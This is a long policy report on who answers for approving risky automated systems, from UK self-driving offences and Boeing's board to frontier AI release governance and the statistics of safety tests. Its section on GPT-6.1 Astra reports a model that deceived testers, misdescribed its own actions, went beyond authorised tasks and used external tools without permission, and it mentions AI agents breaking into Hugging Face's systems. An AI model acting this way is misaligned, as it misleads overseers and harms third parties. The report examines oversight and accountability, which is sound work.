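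Section 24 contains the central offence. A company commits it by giving the government false or misleading safety-relevant information, or by failing to provide safety-relevant information when a regulation or official notice requires it. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have disclosed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

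When a company commits the basic offence, its nominated individual commits it too, unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Other senior managers are liable only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The nominated individual therefore has a stronger personal reason than anyone else in these six regimes to find out what the engineers know. If the engineers find that the sensors work badly in heavy rain and nobody tells her, she will need to show that she had set up a reliable way of hearing about such problems.

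The design comes from a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. They chose not to copy the offences for human drivers because they wanted a no-blame culture in which companies learn from mistakes. But regulators would depend heavily on what companies told them, so the Commissions proposed punishing a lack of candour. They wanted the nominated person to sign the safety case, and they put the burden of proof on her because she would know far more than a prosecutor about what had happened in the company. The Act leaves the details of her role to regulations and does not mention a signature.

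The Commissions also gave an example of when the longer sentence should apply. Suppose a company suppresses two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, which show that its sensors perform poorly at night. The aggravated offence should apply if the vehicle later hits a tree in the dark and kills its passengers, even though neither test involved a tree, but not if the fatal crash happens in daylight.

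None of this has yet been tested at trial. The official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks section 24 as prospective, meaning it is not in force. Rules on permits for passenger services took effect in May 2026, but Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) noted in July that much of the framework still depended on further regulations. No vehicle can be authorised until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and the government published only a consultation draft in June. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

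The Act gives the minister, not the nominated individual, the power to take a vehicle off the road. The minister can suspend an authorisation while officials investigate a suspicion that a vehicle has broken a traffic law or no longer drives safely. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport suggested that companies might also have to submit a documented safety management system with defined roles, which would supplement the offences with something like the aviation model.

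### Boeing's board and the missing reporting system

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a company's board must try in good faith to make sure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. A judge described this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referring patients, and the duty is named after the case. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

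Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The Delaware Supreme Court gave them more hope in 2019, when it allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had no system of its own for monitoring it.

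Two years later the Court of Chancery applied that reasoning to Boeing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss safety regularly. They also alleged that employees could raise concerns internally, but management had no procedure for reporting these or other safety problems to the board. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the board had treated the first crash as a public relations problem when it should have treated it as a warning.

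The shareholders had obtained board documents before they sued, so omissions from the minutes counted against the directors. A board that discusses safety therefore has a reason to record what it asked and heard.

The case settled before any court decided whether the allegations were true. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Congress also responded to the crashes by passing a law directing the FAA to require safety management systems from manufacturers, which changed the aviation rules described above.

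A company whose only product is an AI model would struggle to argue that the model's safety is a side issue for its board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that corporate officers have an oversight duty similar to that of directors, within their own areas. But Delaware judges enforce this duty most readily when a company has broken the law, and they have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. In 2009 the court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the subprime mortgage losses. Where few laws govern what an AI system may do, directors could defend a bad deployment as a misjudged business risk.

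### The EU's duties without an executive

The EU AI Act adds detailed legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems and for providers, meaning the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market under their own name. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness. General-purpose models have separate rules.

Article 17 requires a provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, risk management, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. It must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of these. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the AI system presents a risk even when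 used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article requires an executive to approve a deployment or accept its residual risk. The Act requires the provider's residual risk to be acceptable but does not specify who judges this. A named person signs the provider's declaration that the system conforms to the Act, but the declaration makes the provider responsible, not the signatory. The human overseers in Article 26 are people like the triage nurses, who watch the tool in use and may have had no part in buying it.

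The developer of the triage tool would have had to describe its known limitations in the instructions for use. But in the invented case, the hospital already had that information, and nobody senior read it. The Act gives the hospital several reasons to get such information to senior staff, but lets it decide whose job that is.

Fines fall on organisations. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main provider or deployer duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The provider and deployer duties were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

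### What should the law punish when nobody can measure the risk?

A rule can penalize a bad outcome, a false statement or the lack of a working reporting system. None of the six regimes punishes an individual for a bad outcome alone, and there is a good statistical reason not to. Suppose a triage tool seriously harms one patient in 50,000, and a hospital sees 40,000 patients a year. There is a 45% chance that the tool seriously harms nobody in the first year, however careless the approval was. A tool twice as safe, approved with great care, would still have a one in three chance of seriously harming somebody in that year. Punishing managers for outcomes alone would therefore miss many who were careless and punish some who were careful. It would work better for frequent, visible failures, such as a vehicle that keeps running red lights.

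A prosecutor can prove that a company made a false statement by comparing what it knew with what it told the regulator, without showing how dangerous the system is. That makes the British vehicle offences attractive for AI, where a developer may know of a troubling test result long before anyone can estimate how often the problem will occur. But a company can't withhold a result it doesn't have, so a nervous manager might prefer not to test a vehicle's sensors in rain. An offence of this kind therefore needs a regulator who specifies which tests the company must run and report.

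When a company has a duty to maintain a reporting system, an inspector can check its compliance before anyone gets hurt. Such a duty also suits risks that nobody predicted, since staff can use a confidential reporting line for new hazards as well as known ones. But a system that exists on paper may convey little information, and Delaware law holds directors liable only for bad faith, a standard that is easy for them to meet. Aviation rules are stricter because they specify what information the system must convey and make someone with a budget responsible for acting on it.

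AI's risks are poorly measured, so the best approach is probably to combine the aviation and vehicle rules: a required reporting system, led by an executive with real authority, and serious penalties for concealing what it finds. The government computer rules would add a signed approval that expires. An official who accepts a risk that nobody can quantify is partly guessing, so she should have to reconsider when there is more evidence. The EU Act already has parts of this design, in its testing procedures and its fines for misleading information, but it does not require an executive with that authority.

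| Regime | Who is named | What they sign or accept | Evidence they must have | Can they stop the system? | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 14 CFR Part 5 | An accountable executive | The safety policy; the company identifies which levels of management may accept risks | Regular reports and reviews of safety performance | Yes, as final authority over operations | The FAA can fine the company or act against its certificate |
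| US government computers, SP 800-37 | An authorising official | The residual security and privacy risk of each system | Plans, assessment reports and a list of known weaknesses | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing authorisation | No penalty in the guide; the agency may discipline her |
| English health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A clinical safety officer; top management stays accountable | The officer signs the safety documents | Hazard log and safety case report | The officer can refuse to sign; management decides on the launch | Mostly professional or organisational consequences |
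| British self-driving vehicles, 2024 Act (offences not yet in force) | A nominated individual, if regulations require one | Responsibility for information given to the government | No set list; she must be able to prove due diligence | No; the minister can suspend authorisation | Up to five years in prison, or 14 for the aggravated offence |
| Delaware company law, *Caremark* | The board; officers in their own areas | Nothing specific | Whatever an adequate reporting system brings them | Yes, through their control of the company | Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but must show bad faith |
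| EU AI Act, Articles 17 and 26 (from December 2027) | No executive; the deployer assigns human overseers | A signatory declares conformity for the provider | Test records for the provider, instructions for the deployer | Overseers must have authority to intervene; the deployer must suspend a risky system | Fines on the organisation |

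## Who decides whether a frontier model is released?

None of the six regimes above requires the developer of a frontier model to name the person who approves its release. Developers have mostly settled this themselves, in published safety policies that they can rewrite. At OpenAI the chief executive or his delegate decides, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have given the decision to executives or internal councils, and at Anthropic it is hard to tell who makes the final decision. Governments have begun to demand that developers have a process and describe it publicly, but they rarely specify who decides.

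### From test results to approval at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

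At OpenAI, staff first evaluate the model and its safeguards. Their results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which recommends the safeguards a release would need. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision. Under the governance appendix of OpenAI's framework, that person is also responsible for accepting residual risk. OpenAI therefore comes close to having an accountable manager for each release, although outsiders can't tell from the framework whether Altman or a delegate approved a particular model.

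It is also unclear who is now responsible for the evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether the company's models could help with a biological or cyber attack. In August 2026 the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, a blog post that relays Financial Times reporting. The tests may be just as good as before, but if the Safety Advisory Group receives a misleading result, it is harder to say which senior person should have caught the mistake.

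A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company decides whether residual risk is acceptable. Staff consider how likely and how large the harm could be, whether the safeguards are strong enough, and how much safety margin to add. If they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, they may treat it as having crossed it. OpenAI then records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement, so an approver can watch for those changes after the release.

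OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. The framework contains no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, a model then in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI later confirmed Astra's Critical rating, and the coalition complains that it did so before updating the framework.

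OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes part of the new process, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. It also mentions safety cases, which English hospitals already need for their software. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether every model gets that review.

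### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. By February 2025, the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025).

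In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to accept the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out the terms on which California agreed not to object.

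Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This clause matters because a company writes its thresholds in advance and can only cover dangers it has thought of. Without the clause, if a new model behaved strangely in the last week of testing, an executive could tell the committee that it had still stayed below every threshold.

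Several other terms protect the committee's independence. Its chair can't be a director of the company, but he may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the board. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

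Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, called the arrangement unusual and expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Under the memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. It is less clear whether the committee must approve every major release before it goes out, or only has a right to step in if its members notice a problem in time. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording, partly because nobody outside knows which decisions count as "safety and security".

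The best evidence that the committee's power is real is Kolter's own testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that on many other occasions it had caused delays by asking for more data before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models before release, which is consistent with an approval right. He did not say publicly which models the committee delayed or why.

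The committee also has to find out about a problem before it can act. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. But the memorandum entitles the nonprofit to staff, technology and other support from the company free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. So the nonprofit could probably demand technical help if the committee lacks it.

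Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that such directors will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general anticipated this problem and set a condition, listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

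### Anthropic's trust and the last word

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that plays the same role as OpenAI's framework. Earlier versions, from 2024 and 2025, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for making sure the company followed the policy. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could object but could not veto the decision.

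Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus describes how it is governed. Stokel-Walker observes that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he couldn't recall any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic may well have an internal rule that settles this, but investors and regulators can't learn from the prospectus whom to hold accountable for a release.

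The trust's formal power is to appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. It is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. If the trustees believed that the chief executive was about to release a dangerous model, they could replace directors until a majority agreed with them, and the new board could then order him to stop or dismiss him. This is a great deal of power, but it is slow to use in the days before a launch, and the trustees would first need to hear of the danger.

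This power is also disruptive to use, as OpenAI's history shows. Its board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had prompted the dismissal. A trustee who remembers these events might hesitate to replace a board over one model and might prefer the narrower power that OpenAI's committee has over a single release.

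Frazier calls the selection of five such powerful people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees. That could preserve the company's mission, because the founders care about it, or make the trustees less willing to oppose them.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Other developers have similar policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments to deployment safeguards in 12 of them. The policies that four of the largest companies published in 2025 differ a good deal in how precisely they identify who approves a release.

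Microsoft's policy was the most specific, and it was close to formal risk acceptance. Staff had to send a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who made the final decision. Staff had to argue in the recommendation, among other things, that the model's benefits outweighed its residual risk.

Meta gave the decision to a leadership group, which could approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached a critical capability level could go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. Google has more than one such body, so an outsider couldn't tell who would judge a particular model. xAI's policy relied on risk owners, each responsible for reducing a particular kind of risk, such as the misuse of a model to make weapons. A risk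 owner can say whether her own risk is under control, but someone still has to weigh all the risks together and decide whether to release the model.

A council may make better decisions than a single executive, especially if its members have different expertise. But after a bad decision, each member can blame the others, which is known as the problem of many hands. Companies could reduce this problem by naming the chair as the accountable manager and recording any dissent. Developers often revise their policies on who approves a release, so anyone relying on one should check its date.

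### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent decision against a release came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports the explanation given by Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It had also tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised, without checking with them.

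According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model also used external tools and services without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in a product designed to handle complex work with less human help. Someone who gives such a model an afternoon's work relies on the model's own account of what it did.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. These faults concern how the model tends to behave. Jain did not claim that it had crossed one of the framework's High or Critical thresholds, which concern what a model is able to do. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped a release for a reason that its best-known thresholds don't cover. The clause in California's memorandum applies to this kind of situation.

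However, nothing OpenAI has made public connects the committee with the decision. Jain spoke for the decision, but that doesn't show who made it. Altman, a delegate or the committee could have made it, with or without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what the bar was, how far the model fell short, or whether anyone argued for releasing it anyway. These details matter for accountability because a process in which the safety staff persuaded a reluctant chief executive is quite different from one in which he agreed at once.

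The reports also differ on how final the decision was. Engadget describes the release as cancelled, but adds that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and will investigate the cause of the faults. In November OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company seems to have rejected one version but kept the underlying investment, so it gave up less than it first appears.

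Giving up a planned launch shortly before a developer conference was still a real sacrifice. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and regulators and reporters were watching closely. A refusal in those weeks is weak evidence of how the process works in a quieter year. The two delays Kolter described may be better evidence, since the committee seems to have requested them without publicity, and they became public only because he had to testify.

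OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which it said put it at some competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays TechCrunch. These pauses show that executives will sometimes accept a delay, but not who would refuse to release a finished model that customers are waiting for.

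### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft is not among the six companies.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure the company deals with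 what they find.

The fourth layer is the most important for the accountable manager because it gives technical staff and outside auditors a route to the board. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's safety engineers had no such route. But the committee only oversees the controls. The accord, as Mascellino and Business Standard describe it, does not require the committee to approve a release, allow it to block one, or name the executive who decides. A company could therefore comply with all four layers and still let a product manager launch the model.

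The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard notes that it appoints no common auditor, prescribes no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. It has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems.

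OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have since proposed going further, with shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that they left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Unless that is settled, the executive who wants to release a model might also judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

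### The EU code assigns roles

The European Union comes closest to specifying who inside a developer must do what. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which could pose systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

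The code divides responsibility for these risks into four roles. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages them. Executives who run the relevant part of the business, such as the head of research or product, own and manage the risks. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance that the company's risk management works.

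The code separates the people who take risks from the people who check them, much as banks do. For example, a head of product who wants to launch a model is responsible for its risks, and a colleague with no product to launch checks her work. The code also commits developers to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But it does not require a company to name one person to approve the release, and a company could divide responsibility for risks among several executives.

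A company can also satisfy the code with fairly little public detail. OpenAI names its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company responsible for complying with the code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't explain how directors in Ireland would stop a release that executives in San Francisco had approved. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the nonprofit's agreement with California, for details of how it approves deployments.

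Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Three state laws and the plan a company chooses

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure staff follow the process. The law does not specify who makes the decision. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires a company to "basically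 just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies this much freedom. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that AI changes quickly, so rules written too early could lock in bad practices. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and authorizes government bodies to check their claims. If evidence shows that having a named approver makes releases safer, legislators could later require one.

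The weakness of California's SB 53 is that a company chooses which of its promises become enforceable. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the law, is a watered-down version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that it "may solicit" outside input and drops the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, but that document assigns compliance with the state's law to a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, while the chief executive's responsibility for releases appears in the older one. A sensible lawyer would advise any company to promise less in the document that carries penalties, so this problem probably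 isn't limited to OpenAI.

The Midas Project alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. According to Fortune, the group replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Such disputes give approvers a good reason to settle what their company's rules mean before a model is finished.

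New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach, and *Trust but Verify* describes them as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, though not for release decisions, and would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

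| Requirement | Does it specify who decides on a release? | What it mainly requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No; a board committee oversees the controls | A process: monitoring, internal checks, outside assessment, board oversight | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Partly; it assigns roles to executives and the board, but no single approver | A process with separate roles, and acceptable risk before going ahead | Voluntary code that supports a binding law |
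| California's SB 53 | No; the company designs its own governance | Publishing a framework and following it | Law, with financial penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follows the Californian approach | A company's own process and disclosure | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Follows the Californian approach | A company's own process and disclosure | Law |

California has also turned to older laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, accusing it of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes to how the company works and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that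 every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, its commercial company and up to 100 parties not yet identified. It names no executive. The Foundation's inclusion could matter because its own committee had the power to intervene. If the case goes to trial, the state may be able to find out what the company told the committee about its models, and when.

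## What can test results not tell the person who approves?

The hospital's chief medical officer, the director of lending and the chief executive of OpenAI all depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, how it behaves or how often it fails. A competent reviewer can usually spot a careless evaluation. A method limitation is harder to notice, because it is something a test cannot show however well people carry it out. An approver can leave the calculations to her analysts, but she needs a rough idea of how far she can rely on a good result.

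### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose the hospital's analysts run the triage tool on the records of 300 past patients, and it never puts a critically ill patient near the bottom of the list. The chief medical officer might conclude that such mistakes hardly ever happen, but the arithmetic supports something weaker. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake with probability p each time, the chance of a clean run in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run became less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

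p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests the bound is 0.99%. When n is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, which is easier to remember. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons claimed that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications.

A system that makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 tests could still make them in about 1% of uses. Multiplying that rate by the number of uses gives an estimate of how many mistakes to expect in deployment, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this for language models. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would lead to 10,000 dangerous mistakes.

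| True rate of dangerous mistakes | Expected mistakes in a million uses | Chance that 300 tests find none | Clean tests needed to rule out the rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

The figures in the last column come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), but Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 prompts that tests whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a pass is good evidence against a rate that high. A model that complied with 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing, so tests of this size are poor at detecting rare failures.

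A lower standard of proof requires fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 90% confidence, that an automated control system fails less than 5% of the time. An approver who hears that a system "passed certification" should therefore ask for the maximum failure rate claimed and the confidence level.

She should also avoid treating the upper bound as the likely failure rate. Suppose nurses working alone are known to make a dangerous mistake with 0.5% of patients. If she uses the tool's upper bound of 1%, the tool will look twice as dangerous as the nurses, although its true rate could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in such later calculations, and recommends using everything known about the risk. For the triage tool, that might include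 its record at other hospitals.

### When 300 tests count for less

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and typical of real use. Analysts often write a few scenarios and vary the details, so the tests are not independent. Suppose the 300 tests consist of 12 scenarios with 25 variations each. If the tool handles one version of a chest pain case correctly, it will probably handle the other 24 correctly too, so each of those adds less information than an independent test would.

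Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 tests per group and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 tests are equivalent to about 88 independent tests. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the 300 tests are equivalent to 12 independent tests and the bound is 22%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reports.

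A related problem is what to count as one test. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early chatbot, described 328 prompts, four of which produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur points out that readers therefore could not calculate the failure rate per response, which is the most relevant rate because users receive individual responses.

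Unrepresentative tests are a more serious problem, because analysts cannot correct for cases that are missing entirely. The hospital's analysts sampled only patients with complete records. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients have no earlier records, and the tool makes a dangerous mistake with a fifth of them but never with anyone else. The tool then fails with 1% of all patients, but the analysts could test patients with complete records for years without seeing a failure. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound on the failure rate and make the report more misleading.

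AI developers' tests can be unrepresentative too. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The difference is partly deliberate, because the prompts are meant to imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But a good score on these prompts is weak evidence about ordinary use. Kaur also knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

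### Why a 99% accurate alarm can be wrong 99% of the time

Many safeguards are detectors. A developer might scan conversations for users who are planning a serious attack, and pass the suspicious ones to its staff. Suppose the detector flags 99% of the dangerous conversations (99% sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (99% specificity). An executive could easily misread this as a 99% chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous.

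That depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous conversations are to begin with. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of alarms that are right is:

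sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The developer's own test could easily hide this. If half the conversations in the test set are dangerous, 99% of the alarms will be right, and the developer can truthfully report that figure. For half the alarms to be right in real use, the detector would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

A detector may still be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, reviewers can check all 10,098 in about 840 hours, which is little work for finding 99 planned attacks. But an approver who counts the detector as a safeguard without paying for reviewers has only a list of suspects, most of whom are innocent. She should ask how many alarms to expect in a normal week, how many of them will be correct, and who will check them.

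A high share of correct all-clears can also be misleading. In the same million conversations, 99.99% of all-clears would be correct even if the detector never raised an alarm.

### The Epic sepsis model from 2018 to 2026

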